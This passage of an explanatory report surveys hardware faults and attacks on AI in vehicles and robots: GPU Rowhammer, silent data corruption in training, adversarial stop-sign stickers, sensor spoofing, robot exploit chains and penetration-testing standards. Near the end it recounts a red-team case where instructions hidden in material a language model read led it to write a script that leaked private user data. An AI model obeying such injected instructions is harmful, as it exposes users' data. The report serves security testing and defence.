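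The team also gained full administrator control of the host computer with ECC on. The attacker needed only an ordinary account that could run programs on a GPU not shared with other customers. With the undetected error, the attack worked even when the IOMMU was on. With detected errors, it worked only when the IOMMU was off, and only because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error. That delay would hardly matter in an accidental failure, since a car at 70 km/h moves only 20 centimetres in that time.

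Press accounts differ from the paper. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, reports that the researchers did not demonstrate arbitrary code execution. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that they took control of the host from all four cards with ECC on. According to the paper, they did so with ECC on only from the A6000.

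GPUThor caused no flips on the newer cards and other memory types tested. None of the experiments used a car's computer. In earlier tests on LPDDR4, a type of memory common in phones and embedded computers, it took about 4,800 activations to flip a bit, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000. Embedded memory is therefore not obviously safer, although protections vary between chips.

### Silent errors in data centres

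Chips also go wrong without an attacker. Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without signalling an error. Its causes include wear, radiation and manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Most of the published rates come from companies that train large language models, because they run thousands of GPUs for weeks and compare results closely.

Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), these were 1.4 percent of all unexpected GPU interruptions. If 16,000 GPUs ran throughout, the rate was about one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Google estimated one silent data corruption event every week or two while it trained Gemini.

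*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct count from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. ByteDance's detection system found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident in about 1.9 million GPU-hours, or 222 years of continuous use for a single chip. ByteDance's rate is higher than Meta's partly because its system also caught errors that did not interrupt training. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day and their chips were equally reliable, one of the cars would have an incident about every two days.

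All 13 GPUs had permanent defects, but they produced errors only intermittently. On one of them, the team ran the same small training job 50 times, and only one run went wrong. The fault was in matrix multiplication and appeared only when the numbers fell within certain ranges. When the correct result was about −8.6 × 10^20, the chip occasionally returned something near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

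A factory test can easily miss a defect like this. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. Tests before deployment had caught only 25 percent of the cases, while 40 percent appeared after about a year of use. When the researchers repeated the work that had exposed each defect, some chips failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Repeating the work a million times would have only about a 1 percent chance of exposing the rarest defects.

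Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests miss more than 60 percent of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues report that NVIDIA's own diagnostic tool has a detection rate of about 70 percent, so the rate probably depends a good deal on which tests a company uses. Either way, a car maker cannot rely on a single factory inspection, especially if its chips deteriorate with age.

### Training on machines known to be faulty

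Errors during training end up in the weights, so every car receives the same damaged model. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and gave both the same work. The software carried out every calculation in a fixed order, so any difference in the results came from the hardware.

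On the worst machine, almost 3 percent of the values from one part of the model were wrong, while three machines made no errors in the same test. The team next measured errors in the gradients, which training uses to correct the weights. Even on the worst machine, the error was at most 5.1 percent of the size of the correct gradient.

When the team trained a model from scratch, its loss (the measure of error that engineers watch during training) looked the same on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily apart. This isn't necessarily a problem, because many different sets of weights can work equally well. When the team fine-tuned an existing model to answer questions, most faulty machines changed about as many answers as shuffling the training data did.

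One faulty machine was an exception. On a reading-comprehension task, it produced a model with zero accuracy, while the healthy machine's model reached 91 percent. The faulty machine's model had a jump in loss near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. The same machine produced normal models for two other tasks. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which also used faulty hardware, reports that the damage correlates strongly with training stability.

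A model with zero accuracy would never reach a customer, but a detector that had only become worse at finding people on crutches might.

### Which simulated faults last

Faulty machines are scarce, and researchers cannot choose where the fault is. Simulation solves both problems. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), whose team includes NVIDIA engineers, used the design of the company's H100 chip to simulate permanent defects in its circuits, and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced these patterns on one of 16 GPUs while training small language models, and completed 7,664 training runs.

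Between 57 and 76 percent of the runs ended with a model that predicted text as well as one trained without faults. The outcome depended on the number format, as the results for the smaller of two models show:

| Number format | Unchanged | Changed quality | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits, 5 for the exponent) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16 bits, 8 for the exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
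| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Runs in the 8-bit format crashed most often but almost never produced a model of noticeably different quality. This may be safer, since engineers notice a crash and can repeat the run.

Hardware faults that occurred in at most 1 percent of training steps had no measurable effect on how well the final model predicted text. At 5 percent and above, some models became much worse. Faults early in training did more damage than later ones. Some models with normal loss still did worse on separate language tests.

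In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of brief faults in different parts of a language model's computation during training. A language model uses queries and keys to decide which earlier words matter at each point, and values to carry the content of those words. Faults in the values caused a large jump in the loss, but later training steps mostly repaired the damage. Faults in the queries and keys caused only a small jump, but did the most lasting harm of any faults in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. An engineer who watches only for jumps in the loss will therefore tend to notice faults in the values and miss the more harmful faults in the queries and keys.

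In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped individual bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the final loss. Faults did far more damage in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, than in the forward pass.

Tyagi and colleagues, by contrast, found that errors in the weight gradients did little harm. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU, whereas Tyagi and colleagues averaged the gradients from 16, which dilutes an error on one of them. Averaging does not help with an extreme value, though. If one GPU returns infinity, the average is infinite too, and the whole group's work for that step may be lost.

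### Faults while the model is in use

A finished product mostly runs its model without training it, so later training steps can't repair the effects of a fault. Altenbernd and colleagues describe an experiment by Sun and colleagues, who flipped random bits in language models while the models were answering. The quality of the answers fell more than earlier work had suggested, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones.

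GPUHammer gives the worst case for image models, because its attackers could keep trying until they hit a damaging bit. If all 16 bits of a weight are equally vulnerable, about one in sixteen accidental flips in a weight hits the top exponent bit. Flips in the fraction will usually do nothing. But a car's computer also holds the software that tracks pedestrians or calculates stopping distance, and a flip there can cause a failure even when the model works perfectly.

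### Defences and what they cost

ECC takes up about 6 percent of the memory on the A6000 and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent in the GPUHammer tests. It is a sensible first defence because it repairs most accidental flips in stored weights. However, it does not check calculations, and Zheng and colleagues traced ByteDance's silent errors to the circuits that perform them.

The most thorough way to check a calculation is to do it twice and compare the results, which roughly doubles the work. Repeating it on the same chip catches a momentary fault, but a permanent defect may give the same wrong answer both times, so the second calculation should run on a different chip.

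A checksum is cheaper. If C is the product of two matrices A and B, and **1** is a column of ones, then

C**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up each row of the result, and the right side computes the same totals with less arithmetic. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications and the check only a million. But 16-bit arithmetic rounds its results, so the two sides differ slightly even on a chip without faults. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and could not detect errors reliably.

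Lei and colleagues made the method work at ByteDance by using the more precise sums that GPUs keep internally. When a checksum looks suspicious, their system repeats the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also compares the results of calculations that training already performs twice to save memory. These checks slowed training by 0.86 percent, and other methods later found only one incident that the system had missed. A detector in a car normally performs each calculation once, so it could use the checksums but would have no repeated calculations to compare.

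Range checks reject values outside the limits seen during testing. A check on the weights would catch a weight that jumped to 32,768 but not one that shrank to 0.002. The simplest check, for infinity and invalid numbers only, adds almost no overhead, but most of ByteDance's incidents did not trigger it. Altenbernd and colleagues instead looked for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeated any suspicious step. This added about 1 percent to training time and brought the final loss back to the level of a fault-free run. However, they switched the faults off during the repeated step, whereas a real defect might recur.

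Xia and colleagues calculated the queries and keys twice, monitored the size of other values, and rescaled the gradients so that a flipped exponent bit would more often shrink a number than enlarge it. Together, these methods slowed training by 1.65 percent on one model and 6.76 percent on another, and the final models were close to those from fault-free training. When a fault corrupted only ten values, the size monitor by itself detected 17 of 48 faults on one model and 7 of 48 on the other.

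The weights of a finished product should never change, unlike those of a model in training. The computer can therefore calculate a checksum of all the weights at regular intervals, compare it with the original, and reload the model if they differ. If it does this once a second, a corrupted weight can affect about ten images before the check finds it, and a car at 70 km/h travels 19 metres in that time. More frequent checks find the fault sooner but leave less time and memory bandwidth for the detector.

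A watchdog is a separate timer that restarts a computer, or puts the product into a safe state, if the software stops sending a regular signal. It is cheap and would detect the kind of crash that GPUThor causes. It does not protect against silent corruption, because a detector with a damaged weight can keep sending its signal on time while missing every pedestrian.

### From injected faults to rates on the road

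An injection experiment measures how often a given fault leads to harm, but not how often the fault occurs. In their main comparison, Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault in one of every 100 training steps. They describe their rates as stress tests. Tyagi and colleagues chose fault rates to cover a range suggested by earlier reports.

To estimate the rate of dangerous failures on the road, engineers have to multiply the number of faults per hour by the share of faults that change the model's output enough to matter, and by the share of those that the rest of the product fails to catch. Data from ByteDance's fleet suggest a fault rate of about one incident in 1.9 million hours. At that rate, a product would meet ISO 26262's strictest hardware limit of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours only if no more than about 2 percent of incidents led to a dangerous failure. Engineers could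 measure this percentage by injecting faults into the actual detector and car, provided that the injected faults resemble real ones.

The first number is much less certain for cars than for data centres. A car's computer is exposed to vibration and large temperature changes, but it usually runs for fewer hours and may have stronger built-in checks. The data-centre counts are minimums, because they include only the errors that somebody detected.

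Even experiments on real faulty hardware can give misleading error rates. When Ma and colleagues compared the results of every part of the model, the extra checking slowed the machines and reduced the load on their chips. One machine rarely made errors under these conditions, although it had made them at every step when the team checked less often.

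## Experiments on sensors, perception and vehicle behaviour

Hardware faults can cause a detector to make errors, and so can deliberate changes to the scene. Since 2017, researchers have shown repeatedly that printed stickers can hide a road sign from a detector. They usually report the share of images in which the attack worked, which does not show whether a car that tracks objects from image to image will behave incorrectly.

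### Stop signs in a simulator

An attacker designs a sticker by pasting a pattern onto pictures of a stop sign at many sizes and adjusting it until a detector no longer finds the sign. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested how such stickers affect a car's behaviour. They printed full-size signs with the best published attacks, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then discarded detections in a driving simulator to match those rates while ordinary tracking, planning and control software drove the car.

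The most successful attack hid the sign from one detector, YOLO v2, 71.2 percent of the time. But at 25 to 35 mph, no attack caused a violation in any case where the car obeyed an unaltered sign.

The 71.2 percent is only slightly higher than the 66.4 percent of the time that YOLO v2 missed an unaltered stop sign. Both figures are averages over nine bands of distance, and beyond 20 metres YOLO v2 could not detect even an unaltered sign.

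Tracking made up for many of the other misses. In one case, a car travelling at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop. YOLO v3, a newer detector, still found the altered sign in 90.4 percent of images from 15 to 20 metres away. Baidu's Apollo, a widely used self-driving system, starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and drops it only after six misses in a row. At a 90.4 percent detection rate, six misses in a row would occur less than once in a million sequences if misses were independent, so the car was still tracking the sign when it had to brake.

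Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole car. Earlier attackers had trained their stickers equally on all sizes at which a sign can appear in the image. That size is s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length, L the sign's real size and D its distance. As a car approaches at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s², so the sign appears small in many frames and large in few. The new design, SysAdv, follows this distribution. It also concentrates on the distances that matter, from the farthest at which the detector can find the sign to the shortest at which the car can still stop.

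SysAdv raised violations from zero to about 70 percent of runs on average, ranging from 10 percent for YOLO v5 at 25 mph to 100 percent for the same detector at 35 mph. Using only the realistic sizes gave 20 percent, and using only the critical distances gave 28 percent. So the first experiment produced no violations partly because its attacks targeted the wrong distances, and a car that resists those attacks may still be vulnerable to a better-informed attacker. However, SysAdv requires knowledge of the detector and a good estimate of the car's braking distance.

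Even the original attacks sometimes worked when the car had different settings. At 35 mph, a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs about 20 metres to stop, while one braking at 3.4 needs about 36. The car that brakes more gently has to recognise the sign from farther away, where stickers work better. One of the original attacks caused no violations with firm braking, but with gentle braking it caused them in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and in 50 percent with those of Autoware, another self-driving system.

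Results were worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. A T-shirt printed with an earlier team's unmodified pattern led to collisions with the simulated pedestrian in about 47 percent of runs. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 failed to detect the wearer in 86 percent of images, which left few detections for tracking. The redesigned shirt raised the collision rate to 82 percent.

The simulator also discarded detections at random, each independently of the one before. Real misses tend to cluster, and clustered misses are more likely to produce the six in a row that make a tracker drop a sign. The simulation may therefore have made some attacks look weaker than they are.

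### Four cars on a car-park roof

The same laboratory, at the University of California, Irvine, next tested cars sold to the public. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They agreed with the manufacturers not to say which result belonged to which car, but named five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

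Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, with one car doing both. The team tested these five functions against three published attacks, each designed on two different public detectors. They drove each of the 30 combinations three times at 5 mph in bright sunshine. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers for detectors the attacks were not designed for. The two rates measure different things, because the papers mostly counted images and the car tests counted complete approaches. One attack succeeded 89.8 percent of the time in its own paper but never on any of the four cars.

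The other two combinations succeeded in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, and one used an attack that had worked less than 20 percent of the time in its original paper. A low average success rate across products therefore does not mean that the risk is low for every car. Three runs also leave much uncertainty about any one combination. By the method used earlier for tests without a failure, an attack that fails in all three runs could still succeed up to 63 percent of the time.

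The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales by the five brands, although the team drove only one model from each. A brand may well use different cameras or software in its other models.

### Cars that remember signs

To find out why the attacks failed, the team displayed an ordinary sign to each car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

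If a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign from it becomes harder and making it see a false one becomes easier. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker that hides the sign with 90 percent probability each time has to succeed all ten times, and the probability of that is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A poster that makes the car see a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once. If it works with 10 percent probability each time, its overall probability of success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The poster is therefore nearly twice as likely to mislead the car, even though the sticker is nine times as effective on a single image.

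Wang and colleagues developed two measures that generalise this calculation. They divide the detection distance d into n bands and measure the attack's success in each. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorise a sign, it has d/(vt) moments in all and d/(nvt) in each band. The chances of hiding a sign and of creating a false one are then

SysHA = Π hᵢ^(d/(nvt)) and SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ)^(d/(nvt)),

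where hᵢ and aᵢ are the success rates of the hiding and false-sign attacks in band i, and Π multiplies over all n bands. The ten-moment example is the case in which every band has the same success rate and d/(vt) is 10.

The result depends heavily on t, and the experiments establish only that t is at most one second. For a detection distance of 30 metres and a speed of 25 mph, the same two attacks would do as follows:

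| Time needed to memorise a sign | Number of moments | Hiding a sign (90% each time) | Creating a false sign (10% each time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.7 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.27 seconds | 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.05 seconds (one image) | 54 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. When they applied the hiding attacks to six public detectors that the attackers had not designed against, the average success rate was 39.1 percent when counted by image, but 12.6 percent by the new measure. One team's false-sign attack reached 64.2 percent by the new measure, while its hiding attack reached only 12.4 percent. The team did not try false signs on the four cars, so nobody has confirmed the 64.2 percent figure on a product.

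A sign is also harder to hide from a slow car, because the car has more time to detect it. With a memorising time of one second, a sticker that works 90 percent of the time has a 24 percent chance of hiding a sign from a car at 5 mph and an 82 percent chance at 35 mph. The car-park tests took place at 5 mph, so the same attacks might succeed more often at ordinary road speeds.

The hiding measure also counts detections that come too late to be useful. One attack hid the sign in only 10 percent of images taken 5 to 10 metres away, which sharply lowers its score. But at 25 mph a car needs about 10 metres to stop, even with firm braking, so a detection at that distance cannot prevent a violation. With a memorising time of one second, the attack scores about 11 percent over the full 30 metres and about 43 percent if the last 10 metres are left out. Using the full distance is reasonable for a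 sign on a dashboard display, but it understates the attack's effect on a car that has to stop by itself.

The weakest assumption is that the moments are independent, as it is with two detection channels. If a sticker fools a car either throughout the approach or not at all, a 90 percent rate at each moment is also a 90 percent rate overall, however many moments there are. Each of the 30 combinations gave the same result in all three runs, which suggests that success depended more on the car and the sticker than on chance at each moment.

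Memory does not fully explain the results on the cars either. The one car without memory also resisted every attack, and the car fooled by two attacks had memory. Some stickers probably failed because the car's detector differed from the one they were designed to fool.

Remembering signs helps the car when its detector misses a sign for part of the approach, but it also preserves a single false detection until the car has driven past. A designer could require several detections before the car remembers a sign, which would make false signs harder to create but real ones easier to hide.

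### Errors that start outside the model

In all these experiments, the attacker tried to make the model produce a wrong output. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) compared this approach with attacks on other parts of the vehicle. They used small research robots that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres a second. A neural network takes the camera image and outputs a point to steer towards, and a simple controller turns the wheels.

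The team ran each attack ten times, and each run consisted of five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. The team assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software, except in one test that projected false lane lines onto the track. It mainly measured how far the steering departed from its average in normal driving, on the vehicle's own steering scale.

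| Attack | Steering deviation | Fall in images processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | – |
| Change the steering point after the model has chosen it | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Calculate small image changes that fool the model | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Replace the camera image with an artificial road | 0.34 | 0.8% |
| Project false lane lines onto the track | 0.27 | None |
| Add noise to the camera image | 0.20 | 1.2% |
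| Drop images | 0.08 | 74.8% |
| Delay images | 0.07 | 75.4% |

Changing the model's output had the largest average effect. It took almost no computing power, whereas the image changes designed to fool the model made each image take over thirty times as long to process. Even a perfect model would not have changed the altered output. However, the deviation varied between runs by almost as much as its average size, and the team does not mark it as a statistically significant change from normal driving. The smaller effects of the noise, the artificial road and the projected lines were all significant.

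To stop altered commands, a vehicle can verify the source of each command and reject sudden changes in steering. Nguyen and colleagues propose both checks but did not test them. The projected lanes need a different remedy because the model is following lines that are visible on the floor, and no software has been tampered with. A second sensor might help, since painted or projected lines have no height.

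Dropping or delaying images cut the number processed by about three quarters but hardly changed the steering, probably because the vehicle was slow. At 1.5 metres a second and 30 images a second, the robot moves 5 centimetres between images, and losing three quarters of them raises that to 20 centimetres. For a car at 70 km/h, the distance would rise from about 65 centimetres to 2.6 metres. Measuring how far the steering deviates from its average can also miss danger, because a vehicle that keeps steering straight ahead when it has not yet detected a bend shows little deviation, although it is about to leave the track.

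Other work suggests that delays in detection and tracking can be very dangerous. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called SlowTrack, which slows both by filling the image with false objects. The attack caused crashes in 95 percent of attempts.

### False signals to the sensors

An attacker can also send false signals straight to a sensor. Many self-driving cars carry lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A second laser can imitate the reflections and make the car detect a vehicle that isn't there. In a review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, traced how such errors pass through the rest of the vehicle. (The title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a common name for reviews in security research.)

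The simplest way to make the car brake hard is to place a false vehicle directly in front of it, but Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to create a false object within five metres of a modern lidar. An attacker could instead create one farther away and make it appear to move. The tracker would follow it, the prediction software would extend its path into the car's lane, and the car would brake to avoid the predicted collision. Tracking and prediction make this attack easier, although tracking helped to protect the car from altered stop signs.

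If a car relies mainly on satellites for positioning, forged signals can shift its position estimate until it steers off the road. Sound at the right frequency can disturb the motion sensors that a drone uses to stay level. The drone's controller may use those readings 400 times a second, which leaves little time to detect errors.

Combining sensors blocks many of these attacks, because a false object in the lidar data has no match in the camera image. It does not help when one cause affects both sensors. In one study reviewed by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, a team 3D-printed a traffic cone whose shape made both the camera and the lidar miss it, and the car drove into it. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 attack studies and found that only 6 targeted the step that combines the sensors' data. Sixteen of the 48 proposed combining sensors as a defence, often without testing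 whether it would stop the attack they studied.

Most of this research concerns deliberate attacks, so it gives only indirect evidence about sensors that are dirty, wet or worn. The noisy images in Nguyen and colleagues' tests come closest to a poor camera signal, and they changed the steering less than most of the other image attacks did. Zhang and colleagues note that fog, heavy rain and snow weaken lidar but also make it harder to attack. An attack that works in sunshine may fail in bad weather, when the car is already less able to detect real obstacles.

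Zhang and colleagues drew their diagrams by hand. Two experts worked separately and then settled their differences. The diagrams show which routes from a false signal to a crash are plausible, but not how likely each is. The team says others had overlooked twelve routes, but it tested only some of them.

### How often researchers test the whole vehicle

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed how researchers had evaluated 63 attacks and defences for self-driving vehicles, mostly from 2017 to 2021. They had tested the vehicle's behaviour for only 16 of the 63 (25.4 percent) and had tested the rest on the component alone. For object detection by camera, the most studied component, the share with tests of the vehicle's behaviour was 7.4 percent. Other reviews found system-level tests in 100 percent of the work on drone security and 94 percent of the work on speech recognition.

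More recent reviews do not give a comparable percentage. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and report that most used stored data or simulation and only some included physical tests. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers published up to January 2024 and found just 21 that attacked a learned component and reported a failure of the whole vehicle. Their initial search returned 9,748 papers, but many were on other subjects, so 21 out of 9,748 would be misleading as a percentage.

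Cost explains much of the gap. Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000, and crashing one is dangerous. They instead built a shared simulator and used it to test stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector alone often contradicted those for the whole car. The team also reports that attacks had similar effects in the simulator and in the physical world. This is encouraging, but the Irvine laboratory that produced the simulator also produced the stop-sign study and the car-park tests, so a check by another group would carry more weight.

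The choice of software limits how realistic a simulated car can be. The stop-sign study showed that different braking and tracking settings can raise the share of runs with violations from zero to half. Carmakers rarely publish their settings. A simulator also cannot establish how a driver would react to a missing warning or an unexpected stop.

Small vehicles have real cameras, motors and delays, but little momentum, and they travel at walking pace. Nguyen and colleagues' robots used a single camera, with no second sensor to check it against. The team did not measure collisions or departures from the track, so its results rank the attacks by how much they disturb the steering, not by how dangerous they are.

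Tests on real cars have to overcome these limits, and even simple tests are slow. The car-park team needed more than two hours per car to test each of 14 signs three times. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and by then the daylight, which strongly affects how well a sticker works, would have changed completely.

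## Penetration tests of complete products

A penetration test checks whether an attacker could break into a product's software. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that this had already happened when they altered the steering commands of their small robots. In a penetration test, security specialists attack a finished product with its maker's permission, use the methods a criminal would use, and record how far they get. Independent researchers often do the same with a product they have bought.

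### How a test proceeds

The testers and the maker first agree on a scope, which sets out what the testers may attack and how. Pwn2Own Automotive, a yearly contest in Tokyo with prizes for breaking into car electronics and chargers, sets similar limits in its rules. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive returns to Tokyo with expanded chargers and more* (2025) describes two ways to attack a fast charger in the 2026 contest. In "Field Mode" the charger's door stayed shut, and entrants could use only the charging connector, the touch screen and the contactless card reader. In "Lab Mode" the door was open, which exposed the internal network and service ports. Both modes excluded the payment terminal and the charger's mobile connection, although a criminal could attack either.

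The next step is a threat model, a description of who might attack, what access they would have and what they would want. A car with automatic emergency braking might be attacked by a passenger with a USB stick, or by someone abroad through its mobile connection. For safety, the attackers who matter most are those who could disable the brake or trigger it on an open road. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's tests, recommends starting from the possible harm and working back to the ways of causing it.

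Testers then list everything that accepts outside input, such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, the phone app, the maker's servers and the update system, and look for weaknesses in each. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took apart a Unitree G1, a Chinese walking robot, analysed all its files and monitored what it sent over the network. Testers who receive the design documents can skip much of this work and cover more of the product in the same time.

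When testers find a way in, they demonstrate what an attacker could do with it, preferably without causing harm. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used harmless test data to show that a window-cleaning robot accepted new firmware without checking who had sent it. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that one team at that contest proved its control of a fast charger by installing the video game *Doom* on it.

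The testers' report describes each weakness, the steps that reproduce it and its severity, usually on a scale from 0 to 10 called CVSS. The maker repairs what it can. The testers then repeat the attacks and try variations on them, since a hasty repair may block only the exact version in the report.

Little of this procedure is specific to AI. In its own specification for penetration tests, the ERTMS Users Group (2024), an association of European railway companies, cites four general guides, the oldest from 2008.

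### Scanning and red teaming

A vulnerability scanner automatically compares a product's software and settings with a list of known flaws, and is easy enough to run every night. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested a robotic lawnmower, and a scanner could have identified its outdated remote-login software. It would probably not have detected that every lawnmower of that make stored the same login details, because the list can't include a flaw that nobody has reported.

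Red teaming has two meanings. In computer security, a red team imitates a real attacker against a whole organisation, often without warning the staff, to test whether anybody notices and responds. AI developers usually use the term for attempts to make a model produce harmful output. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviews recent cases and research and finds significant questions about what the term covers. It considers the practice valuable but argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Microsoft's red team does both, since it tests complete applications as well as models.

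It is also harder to check that a flaw in a model has been repaired. A product that accepts a factory password accepts it every time, so one attempt after the repair shows whether it still does. A language model may give a harmful answer to the same request only occasionally. If it does so once in 50 attempts on average, ten attempts would all look safe 82 percent of the time (0.98^10). Even after 50 harmless answers in a row, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful answers would be almost 6 percent. Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times when they checked an image generator for gender bias.

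### Small weaknesses in a chain

Testers often get furthest by combining weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first got into the lawnmower through a developer service port that gave full control without a password. On the robot they found the shared login details, which they used to connect to the maker's message server. The server's administrator account still had its default password, and with it they could see 267 lawnmowers and send commands to any of them.

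*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on a Unitree G1 robot and needed a longer chain of steps to take it over by radio. The robot sent an encrypted key to any Bluetooth device that requested it. Only Unitree's servers could decrypt the key, but they did so for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join a different Wi-Fi network. A programming error in the robot's Bluetooth software then let him run commands with full privileges. The robot loads its programs at unpredictable memory addresses to make such errors hard to exploit, so Laflamme used a separate flaw to learn the address.

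An engineer who examined only the robot could have decided that handing out the key was safe, since nobody nearby could read it. Tests of the servers alone would have shown them decrypting data for logged-in customers, as intended. An engineer would have to consider the robot and the servers together to see why the missing ownership check was dangerous. Similarly, testing each part of an emergency brake separately can miss a dangerous total delay, because each part adds only a little.

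The number of possible chains grows quickly with their length. Ten weaknesses can form 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered sequences of three. Most of these don't produce a working attack, and testers rely on experience to choose the promising ones. A maker that repairs only the weaknesses with high individual scores may leave in place all the weaknesses needed for a serious attack.

A learned component can be one link in an attack chain. In one of Microsoft's tests, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to learn the names of an application's internal functions. They then hid instructions in material that the model read, and the model wrote a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it gave the testers private user data. The attack would have failed if the model had ignored the hidden instructions, or if the application had never run code written by the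 model.

A break-in can also be the first step towards a Rowhammer attack on a product's graphics processor.

### What the standards require

UN Regulation 155, which governs the approval of road vehicles in the European Union, Japan and many other countries, requires manufacturers to manage security risks throughout a vehicle's life. APAC CIOOutlook lists several clauses that make sufficient testing compulsory. According to the *UN ECE R155 Executive Summary*, the approval authority also carries out tests, alone or with the manufacturer, to verify the measures that the manufacturer has documented. The regulation does not prescribe a penetration test. Checking documented measures can confirm that they work, but it may miss vulnerabilities that nobody documented.

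Manufacturers commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434, the security counterpart of ISO 26262, to meet the regulation. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2025) describes the standard's testing requirements as "very high-level". A technical report, ISO/SAE TR 8477, is due to add guidance but no further requirements. A presentation by HORIBA MIRA (2026) lists penetration testing as one of eleven ways to verify a component, and developers choose the ones that suit the component. ISO/SAE 21434 also calls for validation of the whole vehicle. Companies usually do this through penetration testing, according to Packt's *Validation testing*.

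The IEC 62443 security standards for industrial control are stricter. The part on product development, IEC 62443-4-1, requires penetration testing and specifies how independent the testers must be from the developers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends penetration testing for medical devices. It asks makers to report the testers' independence and expertise, along with the scope, duration, methods and results of the tests. This guidance is not binding, but since 2023 a US statute has required makers of connected devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. A maker that skipped penetration testing would have to persuade the agency of this with other evidence.

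The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most other connected products, including consumer robots, but exempts cars and medical devices that have their own rules. From 11 December 2027, makers must test their products' security effectively and regularly, and may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They can choose which tests to use. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

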